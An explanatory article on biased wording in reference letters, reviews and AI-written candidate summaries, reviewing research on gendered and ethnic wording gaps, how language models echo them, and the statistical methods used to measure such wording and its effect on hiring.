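# Biased wording in AI-written candidate narratives and its effect on human reviewers

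## What candidate narratives are and how wording can favour one candidate

A candidate narrative is prose that evaluates a person for a job, a place or a promotion, such as a reference letter, a performance review, a résumé summary or an interview report. Managers, teachers and recruiters used to write these themselves, but some now use a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for part of the writing. Researchers who study the models' prose have taken much of their vocabulary from psychologists and linguists, who had already spent decades comparing the letters people write for men and for women. They are mainly concerned with wording that favours one candidate over another without any false statement.

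> In three years as a project engineer, R. drove the switch to a new stock system at four warehouses, delivered it two weeks early and trained twelve colleagues to run it. R. will succeed in a larger role.

> In three years as a project engineer, R. helped four warehouses through the switch to a new stock system and supported twelve colleagues as they learned to run it. The work finished two weeks early. R. might well succeed in a larger role.

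Both versions give the same job, length of service, number of warehouses, finishing date and number of trainees, so a fact-checker with R.'s file would pass both. In one version R. drove, delivered and trained. In the gentler one R. helped and supported, nobody is credited with the early finish, and the closing prediction changes from "will" to "might well". Someone choosing whom to interview for a post that involves running projects could form a different impression of R. from each version.

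### The kinds of wording

Agentic words such as "drove" and "delivered" present a person as leading, deciding and achieving. Communal words such as "helped" and "supported" present a person as warm, helpful and caring for others. The distinction comes from research on gender stereotypes. *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (Madera, Hebl and Martin, 2009) counts speaking assertively, influencing others and starting tasks as agentic behaviour at work, and helping, accepting direction and keeping up relationships as communal behaviour. Its agentic adjectives include "ambitious", "confident" and "independent", and its communal ones include "kind", "tactful" and "nurturing". Communal wording is praise, but it becomes a handicap when the reader believes the job calls for other qualities.

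Standout adjectives are superlatives such as "exceptional" or "superb". Ability wording credits a person's talent ("a bright, creative analyst"), while grindstone wording credits effort ("a hardworking, diligent analyst"). Trix and Psenka (2003), in *Exploring the color of glass*, named standout and grindstone adjectives after reading 312 letters for people appointed to the faculty of an American medical school in the 1990s. They worried that, because people commonly associate ability with men and effort with women, a woman's hard work reads as making up for talent she lacks, though they saw nothing wrong with diligence itself. Context can cancel this effect. In the strongest letter for a woman in their collection, the writer called her "a superb experimentalist" before adding "thorough and careful", so the grindstone words strengthened the praise.

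The categories also overlap. *Women at Work* (Heilman, Caleo and Manzi, 2023), a review of research on gender bias in employment, describes recent attempts to divide agency into parts, and one of these schemes includes diligence. "Diligent" is therefore a grindstone word on one researcher's list and an agentic word on another's, so two studies can classify the same letter differently.

A doubt raiser is a phrase that makes a reader question the candidate's fitness. Trix and Psenka sorted doubt raisers into six groups. *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (Madera, Hebl and colleagues, 2018) uses four groups, which vary in how openly they express the doubt.

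| Type | Example | How it raises doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | "does not have much teaching experience" | The writer states a weakness outright |
| Hedging | "might not be the best" | The writer admits to being unsure |
| Faint praise | "needs only minimum supervision" | The compliment sets a low bar |
| Irrelevant information | "is active in church" | The reader wonders why the writer had nothing better to add |

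Sorting these phrases takes judgement. Trix and Psenka put a remark about minimal supervision in a separate "potentially negative" group, while the later study calls it faint praise. Some compliments also raise doubts. One recommender in the medical school letters wrote that, given the turmoil in an applicant's personal life, her performance had been especially impressive. Trix and Psenka call this "apparent commendation" because it also tells the committee about the turmoil. Such phrases may carry more weight than their number suggests, because reference letters are usually so positive that a single lukewarm sentence stands out.

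### Why writers choose different words

Most people who write a reference want the candidate to do well, so deliberate prejudice is a poor general explanation for differences in wording. Valian (2005), in *Beyond Gender Schemas*, offers another explanation based on gender schemas, which are shared expectations about what men and women are like. Men and women hold much the same schemas, mostly without noticing. Valian calls her account "cold" because it requires no hostility, only the ordinary habit of sorting people into categories and letting the category affect how one sees them.

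Her clearest illustration concerns height. Experimenters showed college students photographs of other students, each with a desk or doorway in view for scale, and had matched every man with a woman of the same height. The students underestimated the women's heights and overestimated the men's. Their schema, that men are taller than women, was correct on average but still distorted their estimates of individuals. Professional competence leaves far more room for interpretation than height, which anyone can check with a tape measure.

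Heilman's lack of fit model, proposed in 1983, explains why such expectations do more harm in some jobs than in others. People tend to expect women to be communal. They also tend to think of senior management, science and the military as work for agentic people, so they expect women to do it less well. According to Heilman and colleagues, that expectation affects what an evaluator notices and remembers, and how they interpret it. Writing a reference involves all three, since the writer has to reduce several years of someone's work to a page. The model predicts no such penalty for women in jobs that people regard as gender-neutral or as women's work, and a smaller one where the evaluator has plenty of relevant information about the individual.

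The usual explanation fits the letters reasonably well, but letters alone cannot confirm it, as Madera and colleagues acknowledge in their study of agentic and communal wording. A writer might see a woman as warmer than a man, or might see both as equally warm but feel more comfortable mentioning it for the woman, and the letters would look the same. The candidates may also actually have differed. The theory may be incomplete too. *Behind Closed Doors*, a 2026 paper, argues that linking women with warmth overlooks an "uncommunal" stereotype of women that exists alongside it. Most of this work concerns gender, and Madera and colleagues note that their research on doubt raisers did not examine applicants' race.

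Stereotypes also include ideas about how women *should* behave, and Heilman and colleagues describe social penalties for women who go against them. Editing a woman's letter to use the same agentic wording as a man's would therefore not necessarily lead readers to see her the same way.

### How language models come to write about candidates

A language model has never worked with the candidate. It continues a prompt with text that resembles the human writing it learned from, so it can repeat the wording habits that schemas produced in that writing.

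*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of asking a model for a letter. With a bare prompt, the user supplies little more than a name, an age and a gender, and the model makes up the rest. More realistically, the user supplies a short biography and the model turns it into a letter, sometimes adding claims that the biography does not support. The example in the title comes from bare prompts. When asked for a letter about Kelly, a 22-year-old female student, ChatGPT wrote a paragraph about teamwork and interpersonal skills that ended by calling her a "well-liked member" of the academic community. For Joseph, a male student of the same age at the same university, it used the phrases "natural leader" and "role model".

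One paragraph each about Kelly and Joseph cannot show how often this happens. But the comparison has an advantage over any archive of real letters, because neither has a real career that could explain the difference. Researchers use the same advantage in name-swap audits, where they give a model the same facts under different names or genders and compare the text or scores it produces.

AI-written narratives reach reviewers in several ways. A professor can send a drafted reference to an admissions committee, and a manager can turn a year's notes into a performance review that others consult when deciding on promotion. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) describe how recruiters use résumé summaries and interview reports, based on interviews with 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025. One recruiter has an AI note-taker summarise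 a candidate's answers and puts the summary in the file for the hiring manager. The file also includes the full transcript, but the recruiter said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to review it. Another tells a bot what to summarise, such as a candidate's experience with large clients, and copies the result into the candidate's scorecard. The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they alone made the hiring decisions. At that stage, though, a manager who reads only the summary sees the candidate described entirely in the model's words.

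It remains unclear how often AI is used to write candidate narratives. LinkedIn and many start-ups now build generative AI into their recruiting products. Surati and colleagues cite adoption rates of up to 80%, but for generative AI in workplaces generally. The interviews cannot be used to estimate the share of candidates described by AI either, because the researchers sought out people who already used AI in hiring.

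### Writing and reading

Biased wording can lose a candidate a job only if the writer, human or model, describes candidates from different groups differently and that difference changes the reader's decision. These two conditions need separate studies.

Economists draw a related distinction between direct and systemic discrimination. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the field, describes Bohren, Hull and Imas's version. Discrimination is direct when a decision-maker treats two people with the same signals differently because of who they are. Systemic discrimination is the rest of the total gap, and it can come from earlier stages of people's lives or from other institutions. For candidate narratives, this means a direct disparity is a gap in outcomes between groups whose candidates have identical narratives. A systemic disparity arises when equally good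 candidates receive different narratives and the reader does not correct for the difference.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that 30% of letters for women contain a doubt raiser, against 20% of letters for equally good men. A committee that pays no attention to gender interviews 60% of the candidates with clean letters and 40% of those whose letters contain a doubt raiser. The interview rates are then:

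- women: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%
- men: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

The direct disparity is zero because the committee treats identical letters identically, but women still lose two percentage points. In this simple case, the gap is the difference in how the letters are worded multiplied by the committee's penalty for that wording (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02). If either is zero, the gap disappears. Two sizeable effects can also produce a small gap, so a striking difference in word use is not enough to establish a large gap in outcomes.

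An audit of this committee would find nothing wrong with it. Madera and colleagues likewise point out that even-handed readers of real letters can obscure a bias that entered when the recommender wrote them. A committee that knew about the pattern could discount doubt raisers in women's letters, but it would then be treating identical letters differently, replacing a systemic disparity with a direct one in women's favour.

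A two-point difference could matter if small disadvantages accumulate, as Valian argues they do. She cites a computer simulation of an organisation with eight levels, each starting with equal numbers of men and women. A bias that accounted for 1% of the variability in promotion eventually left the top level 65% male. The simulation assumes that the bias favours men every time, which is a strong assumption to make about wording, but researchers take small effects seriously because they can add up in this way.

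The reader may also be a machine evaluator, a language model that scores or ranks candidates from text. It too may respond to wording as well as to facts.

### A score and the prose beside it

Hiring tools can produce a score as well as a narrative. One of the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed asks ChatGPT for the percentage match between a résumé and a job description, and calls the answer "a helpful tip". A score and a narrative about the same person can carry different biases, because the narrative also involves dozens of small choices about verbs, order, emphasis and hedging. An auditor can compare average scores between groups in an afternoon, and a developer can adjust them until they match, but neither step checks or corrects the wording of the narratives. Both descriptions of R. could accompany the same score of 8 out of 10. The two biases could even run in opposite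 directions, with women receiving slightly higher scores on average but more hedges in their narratives.

Heilman and colleagues find that vague criteria leave more room for bias than concrete ones. A sales figure, which counts something, is harder to distort than a judgement about who is an inspiring boss. A model's score of 8 out of 10 for leadership is still a vague judgement, so readers should not trust it just because it is a number. If a machine evaluator derived the score from a narrative, any problems with the wording may carry over into the score.

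Reviewers have to combine a candidate's score with the written narrative. Heilman and colleagues describe studies in which evaluators with several pieces of information about a candidate changed how much weight they gave each one to justify a biased choice. A high score above a lukewarm paragraph gives a reviewer room to do the same. To measure the effect of the paragraph alone, an experimenter has to hold the score fixed and change only the wording.

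## How researchers measure gendered wording

Most readers can see that "drove the switch" gives R. more credit than "helped four warehouses through the switch". To compare thousands of letters, researchers have to score such differences numerically. Their methods range from ratings by trained people to scoring by language models, and two methods can produce different scores for the same letter.

### Human coders

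Trix and Psenka coded their medical school letters themselves. They knew each candidate's gender and were looking for differences between men and women, so their expectations may have influenced the results. Madera and colleagues guarded against this in their study of doubt raisers. They removed all information about the applicants' and writers' gender from 624 letters and kept their three trained coders unaware of the study's purpose. The coders rated each letter on the four types of doubt raiser, from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("very much"), and counted the instances.

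An intraclass correlation measures how far coders' ratings reflect differences between the letters rather than between the coders, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.86 for a single coder and 0.94 for the average of all three. These values are high for such a subtle judgement, so the coders applied the definitions consistently. A search committee might still overlook phrases that a trained coder marks.

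Human coders handle negation, context and backhanded compliments better than any word count, but the method is laborious because three people had to read every letter.

### Word lists and word weights

Using a word list takes much less work. A program counts how often the listed words appear, and anyone can repeat the count and get the same answer. Wan and colleagues used an agentic list with ten entries, including "outspoken" and "ambitio*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. Their communal list has twelve, including "help", "kind" and "warm".

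The forceful version of R.'s reference contains none of the ten agentic entries, because "drove", "delivered" and "trained" are not among them. A longer list can help. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* describes one of nearly 2,000 verbs, in which "searched" is rated as giving its subject high agency and "waited" low agency. But matching words against a list cannot distinguish "a kind colleague" from "the kind of colleague who misses deadlines", and a simple count includes "not ambitious" as a mention of ambition.

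Word counts can also reflect a candidate's occupation rather than gendered wording. Wan and colleagues' list of ability words includes "research" and "analy*", and their list of personal words includes "child". A letter for a research analyst will therefore seem to emphasize talent, and one for a child psychologist will seem to emphasize family life. Such counts are safest for comparing candidates in the same job.

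Raw counts also rise with letter length. The letters in the doubt raiser study averaged 722 words but varied widely, and longer ones tended to contain more doubt raisers. Madera and colleagues therefore controlled for length. Researchers can also divide each count by the number of words. Either adjustment can hide part of a bias if writers give one group shorter letters.

Some words are so common that they barely distinguish one letter from another. Term frequency–inverse document frequency, or tf-idf, gives these words less weight. One common version is:

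weight = (share of the letter's words that are this word) × ln(number of letters ÷ number of letters containing it)

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 letters, 50 contain "brilliant" and 990 contain "research". A 100-word paragraph uses "brilliant" once and "research" three times. "Brilliant" has a weight of 0.01 × ln(20) = 0.03, about 100 times the weight of "research", which is 0.03 × ln(1.01) = 0.0003.

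Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, used tf-idf to sort nearly 9,000 reference letters for academic economists. They analysed only the final paragraph, where referees sum up the candidate, and surveyed economists at British universities to validate their word categories. They classed a letter as ability if only its weight for ability words was above the sample median, grindstone if only its weight for grindstone words was, mixed if both were, and neutral if neither was.

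These types are easy to understand and reuse in experiments, but the cut-off treats a paragraph just above the median the same as one full of superlatives. The types also depend on the rest of the collection, so adding more effusive letters could turn an ability letter into a neutral one.

### Odds ratios and association tests

With a word list, the researcher decides in advance which words matter. An odds ratio can instead pick out the words that differ most between letters for men and letters for women. For a given adjective:

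odds ratio = [m ÷ (M − m)] ÷ [f ÷ (F − f)]

Here m is the number of times the adjective appears in men's letters, M is the total number of adjectives in those letters, and f and F are the same counts for women's letters. In an invented example, "confident" accounts for 30 of 1,000 adjectives in men's letters and 20 of 1,000 in women's, so the odds ratio is (30 ÷ 970) ÷ (20 ÷ 980) = 1.52. The word is more typical of men's letters if the ratio is above 1 and of women's letters if it is below 1.

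Rare words make the ratio unstable. A word that appears twice for men and once for women has a ratio of about 2, which could easily happen by chance. When Wan and colleagues ranked adjectives in letters by Alpaca, a small open model, "orange" and "non" were among the ten most typical of men's letters. "Actor" and "actress" appeared in the corresponding lists of nouns, which reflects English usage more than opinions of the candidates. For a smaller set of 120 letters, the researchers pooled words into nine categories because counts for single words would have been too low.

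They then ran a word-embedding association test (WEAT) on some of the most gendered words. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. The test compares how close two sets of words are to two reference sets, such as career words ("salary", "office") and family words ("home", "parents").

In an invented example, "warm" has a similarity of 0.30 to the family words and 0.10 to the career words, a difference of 0.20. For "respectful" the similarities are 0.18 and 0.13, a difference of 0.05. The association with family is therefore stronger for "warm", by 0.15. The standard test averages these differences over each set of words, then divides the gap between the two averages by the spread of the differences.

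The embeddings come from other texts, so the test measures which words a word usually appears with, regardless of what it meant in a particular letter. Wan and colleagues also ran the test only on words that fit one of their nine categories, several of which they had built around gender stereotypes. This selection made a stereotyped result more likely, so the test adds little independent evidence.

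### Sentence classifiers

A classifier labels whole sentences, so it can take context into account. Researchers usually fine-tune a small pretrained language model such as BERT, which means training it further on labelled examples. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from biographies in two versions, one agentic and one communal. Two people then labelled the results, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases, leaving 3,724 sentences.

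Agreement between the two people and ChatGPT's intended label was 0.90 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But that figure covers only the final set, which excludes ambiguous sentences, and it counts ChatGPT's intended label as a third rater. Wan and Chang used 373 of the sentences to compare several methods.

| Method | Sentences labelled correctly |
|---|---|
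| Word lists | 46.7% |
| Sentiment classifier (positive or negative tone) | 52.3% |
| Llama 2, given definitions and examples | 54.3% |
| Llama 2, given definitions only | 63.7% |
| Earlier classifier by Wan and colleagues | 66.5% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 88.2% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 91.3% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 91.7% |

The word lists did only as well as a program that always answered "communal", which would have been right for 46.7% of the test sentences. Most sentences probably contained no listed word, so the word-list program fell back on a default. The result therefore shows how rarely the lists applied, but little about how accurate they were when they did.

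The earlier classifier had scored about 90% on its own test set, so a high score on one collection may not carry over to another. BERT's 91.7% may not carry over either, because ChatGPT wrote both its training and test sentences to be clearly agentic or clearly communal. Real letters also contain many sentences that are neither, such as "R. joined us in 2019", but the classifier has no neutral label.

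Wan and Chang summarise a group's texts with the agentic-communal ratio gap, which despite its name is a subtraction:

ratio gap = % of sentences that are agentic − % that are communal

gender difference = men's ratio gap − women's ratio gap

Suppose a set of 20-sentence letters averages 12 agentic and 8 communal sentences for men, and 10 of each for women. Subtracting the communal percentage from the agentic percentage gives a gap of 60 − 40 = 20 points for men and 50 − 50 = 0 for women, so the gender difference is 20 points. On average, the men's and women's letters differ by only two sentences in twenty, or 10%. The measure doubles this difference because every sentence is counted as either agentic or communal, so two fewer agentic sentences means two more communal ones.

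Using percentages largely removes the effect of letter length, but occupation still affects the result. In the online biographies that Wan and Chang analysed, the ratio gap was about 42 for female rappers and about 29 for male yoga teachers. A sample with mostly female rappers and male yoga teachers would seem to favour women, even though men had the higher figure within each occupation. The labels also depend on the job, because the annotators' instructions defined communal language as "more social or service-oriented", which describes much of a good nurse's professional achievement.

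Other classifiers give a score instead of a label. Nikadon, Suitner and colleagues (2025) built *BERTAgent* by fine-tuning a model on text that people had rated for agency. In four validation studies, they found that it matched related measures better than earlier tools did. Examples in its *Tutorial* show how it handles negation and word sense. "Hard working individual" scores 0.44 and "hardly working individual" scores −0.57. "They are submissive" scores −0.68, while "They submitted a paper" scores 0.04.

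Spelling and names can affect the score. "We should take control" scores 0.57, but the same sentence with two spelling mistakes scores 0.37. Changing "Karen" to "Jane" in a sentence about running for office moves the score from 0.33 to 0.35. That change is tiny, but names should not affect the score in an audit of gendered wording, so it is safest to mask names and pronouns before scoring.

A score can also look more precise than it is. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) applied Wan and Chang's classifier to résumé summaries that models wrote for the same applicant under different names. One summary for a chief executive post mentioned "the ability to direct staff" and scored 0.08, while another mentioned "staff management" and scored 0.90. Many readers might hardly notice the difference in wording. The scores are the classifier's estimated probability that a sentence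 is agentic, so the second sentence is not eleven times as agentic as the first.

### Language models as raters

Researchers can also ask a language model to rate a text. This requires no training data, and the instructions can cover any quality the researcher can describe. But the results depend heavily on the instructions. In Wan and Chang's comparison, adding examples to the definitions made Llama 2 less accurate. That was a small model from 2023, so its scores are a poor guide to current models, but researchers still need to check any new rater against human ratings.

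Nghiem and colleagues had two models score candidates from 1 to 10 for competence, agency and overall fit. They defined agency differently for these raters than for the sentence classifier, so the two agency results are not interchangeable. Human resources professionals did not check the scores. A model that rates text may also share the biases of the model that wrote it, and if it is given the candidate's name, the scores will reflect the rater's bias as well as the writer's.

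### Grouped letters and chance findings

Even when wording is measured perfectly, treating every letter as separate evidence makes chance differences look more certain than they are, because letters about the same person tend to resemble one another. Statisticians call such letters nested within candidates. The 174 applicants in the doubt raiser study had an average of 3.59 letters each. Madera and colleagues used a model that allows for nesting and found that differences between applicants accounted for 14% of the variation in doubt raisers. By a standard approximation, the 624 letters then carry about as much information as 624 ÷ (1 + 2.59 × 0.14) ≈ 458 independent ones.

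Hochleitner and colleagues made a similar adjustment by grouping letters by candidate when they calculated their margins of error. This grouping does not account for letters written by the same referee, although about 4,300 referees wrote some 8,600 of the letters. In an audit of a language model, the equivalent group is all the letters generated from one biography, since generating more letters from it does not add more candidates.

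Testing many kinds of words makes false positives more likely. At the usual 5% threshold, nine independent tests have a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of producing at least one "significant" difference where none exists. Comparing 500 adjectives would produce about 25 such differences. Researchers can choose one main measure in advance or set a stricter threshold. Madera and colleagues tested all doubt raisers together before looking at the four types.

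Small samples can easily miss a real difference. Hochleitner and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of their letters to see how many they needed to detect a gender gap. The gap in ability letters, about 3.5 percentage points in the full sample, became statistically significant only at around 3,000 letters. The smaller gap in grindstone letters required more than 4,100. A study of a few hundred letters that finds no such gap is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

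### Gaps that cancel out

An average near zero can also hide large differences in opposite directions. In the student reviews of professors that Wan and Chang analysed, the overall gender difference in ratio gaps was about 1.5 points in men's favour. The difference was 44 points in men's favour in accounting, but 21 points in women's favour in fine arts and 19 points in women's favour in economics. Some of this spread must be due to chance, since the economics figure is based on only ten reviews of women.

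To separate the effect of a candidate's name from random variation, Nghiem and colleagues had each model summarise the same résumé twice under the same name. They measured how much the agency score changed between the two runs and set a threshold that only 5% of these changes exceeded. They then counted how often changing the name shifted the score by more than that threshold. Because this method ignores the direction of each change, it can detect a model that reacts strongly to names even when the gains and losses for each group average out to zero.

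## What studies of real recommendation letters found

Most of the evidence on letters written by people comes from universities and medical schools, where letters stay on file and researchers can sometimes get permission to read them. Nearly all the studies compare letters for men with letters for women. Several found women's letters weaker in some respect, others found little or no difference, and a few found women's letters stronger.

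### Medical faculty in the 1990s

Trix and Psenka read medical school letters from 1992 to 1995, of which 222 were for men, 89 for women and one for a couple. Doubt raisers appeared in 24% of the letters for women and 12% of those for men. Trix and Psenka also identified "letters of minimal assurance", which leave out something a reader expects, such as any detail of the candidate's record. These made up 15% of the letters for women and 6% of those for men.

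Grindstone adjectives appeared in 34% of women's letters and 23% of men's. Slightly more of the women's letters contained at least one standout adjective (63% against 58%), but the men's letters that contained any had an average of 2.0, against 1.5 for the women's. Across all letters, the average was about 1.2 standout adjectives for men and 0.9 for women. About half the letters in each group included the word "research". Among these, 62% of the men's letters included it more than once, compared with 35% of the women's.

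Trix and Psenka reported p-values of 0.01 for doubt raisers and 0.021 for letters of minimal assurance, although Madera and colleagues later wrote that the study used no inferential statistics. A more serious weakness is that Trix and Psenka did not adjust for several letters describing the same person. At roughly three letters each, the 89 letters for women describe only about 30 women, so a few candidates with lukewarm referees could account for much of the gap.

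The study also did not control for the candidates' publications or experience, and it included only people the school had hired, so letters that led to a rejection are missing. The gap among all applicants was wider than the one Trix and Psenka found if the school was more likely to reject women than men over a doubt raiser, and narrower if it was less likely to.

### Chemistry, geoscience and psychology

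*Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes two larger studies of scientists. In 2007 Schmader and colleagues analysed 886 letters for faculty posts in chemistry and biochemistry, and found more standout words in the letters for men. In 2016 Dutt and colleagues rated 1,224 whole letters for postdoctoral fellowships in geoscience as excellent, good or doubtful, which is closer to what a selection committee does than counting words. Women were half as likely as men to have an excellent letter, and the gap was similar whether the letter writer was a man or a woman.

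Madera, Hebl and Martin (2009) found that letters described men as more agentic and less communal than women. The later study of doubt raisers by Madera and colleagues used the same letters, so the two papers are evidence about only one group of applicants. The group consisted of 85 women and 89 men who applied for eight assistant professor posts in one psychology department in the southern United States.

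The coders found doubt raisers in the following shares of letters:

| | Letters for women | Letters for men |
|---|---|---|
| At least one doubt raiser | 54% | 51% |
| Two or more | 13% | 7% |
| Negativity | 14% | 10% |
| Hedging | 20% | 15% |
| Faint praise | 30% | 24% |
| Irrelevant information | 12% | 16% |

Women were only slightly more likely than men to have a letter with at least one doubt raiser, but nearly twice as likely to have one with several. Letters for women averaged 0.69 doubt raisers and letters for men averaged 0.55, a difference of about one doubt raiser for every seven letters. Two-thirds of the doubt raisers concerned research. One writer thought a woman "unlikely to become a superstar", and another complained that a man's projects "seemed stuck approximately 90% of the way to publication".

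Madera and colleagues then controlled for ten things that might explain the gap: total publications, first-author publications, the impact factor of the applicant's best journal, honours, postdoctoral years, courses taught, the ranking of the applicant's university, years in graduate school, the post applied for and the length of the letter. A statistically significant gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation remained, though the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly double that. Negativity, hedging and faint praise each showed a significant gap as well, but irrelevant information did not. It appeared in more of the men's letters, but the adjusted ratings leaned slightly the other way, so there is no good evidence of a difference.

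Men and women wrote doubt raisers at similar rates, which fits Valian's view that both sexes hold much the same schemas. The gap between letters about women and letters about men is far smaller than the two-to-one ratio in the medical school letters. The psychology letters were about three times as long, which left more room for reservations about any candidate, and their coders did not know whom each letter described.

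Madera and colleagues also report that the men and women did not differ significantly on the ten controls taken together. This is weak evidence that the two groups were equally accomplished, because the test's degrees of freedom imply that it covered only about 61 of the 174 applicants, too few to detect a moderate difference. The groups did differ clearly on one measure, postdoctoral experience, which averaged 1.4 years for the men and 0.7 for the women.

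### Economics

The largest collections come from economics, where new PhDs apply to many employers at once and each sends about three letters. Hochleitner and colleagues classified 8,624 letters for 2,881 candidates who applied to a British university between 2017 and 2021. A quarter were ability letters, which stressed talent alone, and a fifth were grindstone letters. Women were 3.55 percentage points less likely than men to get an ability letter and 2.30 points more likely to get a grindstone letter. Neutral letters were equally common for both.

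*Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2024) analysed 6,362 letters for 2,227 candidates who applied to an American policy institution between 2017 and 2020. The two collections cover almost the same years of the same job market, so they probably share many letters. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated samples.

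In the American collection, the share of grindstone words was 7% higher in women's letters. The average letter contained only 2.4 such words, so the difference amounts to one extra word in every six letters. Women's letters were about as long as men's and had a similar share of standout words. Hirtle and Kovner note that these results are sensitive to the choice of word list.

Most letters say what kind of department should hire the candidate. Hirtle and Kovner therefore also measured how often letters recommended the candidate to a "top" or "leading" department, which economists would recognise as important. They excluded phrases such as "all but the very best" and checked the results by hand. They found such a recommendation in 12% of letters. The figure was 13% for men and, after controls for field and university, about 1.6 percentage points lower for women.

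That 1.6-point gap is significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level once Hirtle and Kovner control for who wrote the letter. They suggest that much of the gap arises because women more often have female referees, who make fewer top recommendations for candidates of either gender. But by their own figures, this seems to explain only about 0.2 points. Women wrote 22% of the letters for female candidates and 15% of those for male candidates, and female referees were about 3 points less likely to make a top recommendation (0.07 × 3.1 ≈ 0.2).

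A stricter test compares letters by the same referee. In that comparison, the gap shrinks to 0.8 points with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is compatible both with no bias and with a gap as large as the original one.

### Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates

Differences by ethnicity were much larger. In Hirtle and Kovner's collection, 37% of candidates identified as Asian. Letters for these candidates were about 100 words shorter than letters for other candidates, with fewer standout words and more grindstone words. Nearly 15% of letters for white candidates contained a top recommendation. The rate for Asian candidates was 4.5 to 6 percentage points lower, so they were 30 to 40% less likely to receive one.

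The gap for Asian candidates was still 7.6 points when Hirtle and Kovner compared letters by the same person, so less generous referees don't explain it. Weaker universities don't explain it either, because the gap grew to 15 points among candidates from the top ten departments. Asian referees were no more generous to Asian candidates than other referees were.

The data do not include citizenship, but many of the Asian candidates were probably international students. Asians made up about three times as large a share of the economics PhDs in the sample as they do of the US citizens and permanent residents who earn the degree. Differences in native language or in where candidates wanted to work may therefore explain part of the gap.

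Letters for Black and Hispanic candidates contained about 6% fewer standout words than letters for white candidates, but were equally likely to include a top recommendation. Hirtle and Kovner combined the two groups because only about 1% of candidates were Black, so the result mostly describes Hispanic economists. They also cite two studies of letters for American hospital residencies, by Powers and colleagues (2020) and Chapman and colleagues (2022). Both found less favourable wording for under-represented minorities but little or no difference by gender.

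### From letters to jobs

Hochleitner and colleagues linked the letters to the first jobs of 1,862 candidates who found academic posts, 28% of them at one of the world's top 200 institutions for economics. Among candidates with neutral letters, women were 11.3 percentage points more likely than men to get a job at one of these institutions, and women with ability letters had a similar advantage. Among candidates with grindstone letters, women were about 3 points less likely than men to get one. The researchers call these patterns correlational, because a grindstone letter may go to a candidate who would have struggled anyway.

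To get closer to cause and effect, Hirtle and Kovner used the referee's generosity as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the letter but should have no other connection with the job. Some professors recommend many of their students to top departments and others recommend almost none, so two equally good students can get different letters because they had different advisers. Hirtle and Kovner predicted the strength of each letter from its writer's general tendency, then compared the jobs of candidates with stronger and weaker predicted letters.

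By this estimate, a top recommendation raises the chance of a job in a top-20 department by 16.6 percentage points. The effect is very large, since only 6% of all candidates got such a job. An ordinary comparison of candidates with and without a top recommendation gives almost the same figure, 16.7 points.

The method works only if generous referees neither attract better students nor help them in other ways, such as by phoning colleagues. Hirtle and Kovner argue that students mostly end up with an adviser in their own field, whatever their ability, but accept that a strong letter may partly reflect an adviser's wider support.

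They also do not say whether they left out a candidate's own letter when estimating the referee's general tendency. If they included it, and a referee has only two letters in the sample, half of that estimate would come from the letter whose effect they want to measure. This would pull the result towards the ordinary comparison, so the close match between the two figures is less reassuring than it looks.

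Taking the estimated effect of 0.166 at face value, we can make a rough calculation of how much the gaps in top recommendations reduce candidates' chances of a top-20 job. For women, a gap of 1.6 percentage points multiplied by 0.166 gives a reduction of about 0.3 points. For Asian candidates, a gap of 6 points gives a reduction of about 1 point.

Women in the sample were still about 3 points more likely than comparable men to get a top-20 job, so something else in the hiring process more than made up for their letters. Asian candidates, by contrast, were about 5 points less likely than white candidates to get one of these jobs, even after Hirtle and Kovner accounted for their letters.

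### The case against a general bias

*Assessing Gender Bias in Particle Physics and Social Science Recommendations for Academic Jobs* (Bernstein, Macy and colleagues, 2022) used 2,206 letters from 2011 to 2017 to compare experimental particle physics, where women make up only about 15% of faculty, with psychology and sociology, where women are far better represented. If gender schemas shape letters, the effect should be easy to find in physics.

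The researchers found few gender differences in either physics or the social sciences. Letter writers did not describe women as more communal, less agentic or less outstanding than men. In physics, they called women "brilliant" nearly three times as often as they did men. Standard word lists leave out most of the words in a letter, so the researchers also searched the full vocabulary for words associated with one gender. They found some differences favouring men in physics and women in the social sciences, but many of the gendered words named research topics, such as family processes or neuroscience.

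Bernstein and colleagues also object to how earlier studies reached their conclusions. Many of the reported effects amount to about one word per letter. Of the geoscience letters that Dutt and colleagues rated, 530 came from outside the United States, where referees tend to be less enthusiastic. That could explain the gender gap without referees treating men and women differently, but only if women had more of the foreign letters.

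Their most interesting objection is that letters for women could contain more communal words even if every referee described men and women the same way. Female candidates tended to ask women for letters, and in the social sciences female referees used more communal words than male ones did. The referee's gender is therefore a plausible alternative explanation for findings about communal wording. It is a less convincing explanation for doubt raisers, because Madera and colleagues controlled for it and found that it made no difference.

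Letters for men also contained odd personal remarks. One referee cited a man's "two adorable children" as evidence that he suited the job. Another compared a male physicist to Eeyore, the gloomy donkey in *Winnie-the-Pooh*, apparently as a compliment.

Medicine is where Trix and Psenka found some of the widest gaps, but Hirtle and Kovner list four later studies of letters for residency programmes, published between 2019 and 2022, that found no gender differences or only minor ones. Bernstein and colleagues quote one of them, on orthopaedic surgery, which found the language for men and women "overall similar", with minor differences in women's favour. Zhao and colleagues found that women applying for master's courses in computer science and data science had longer and more positive letters than men.

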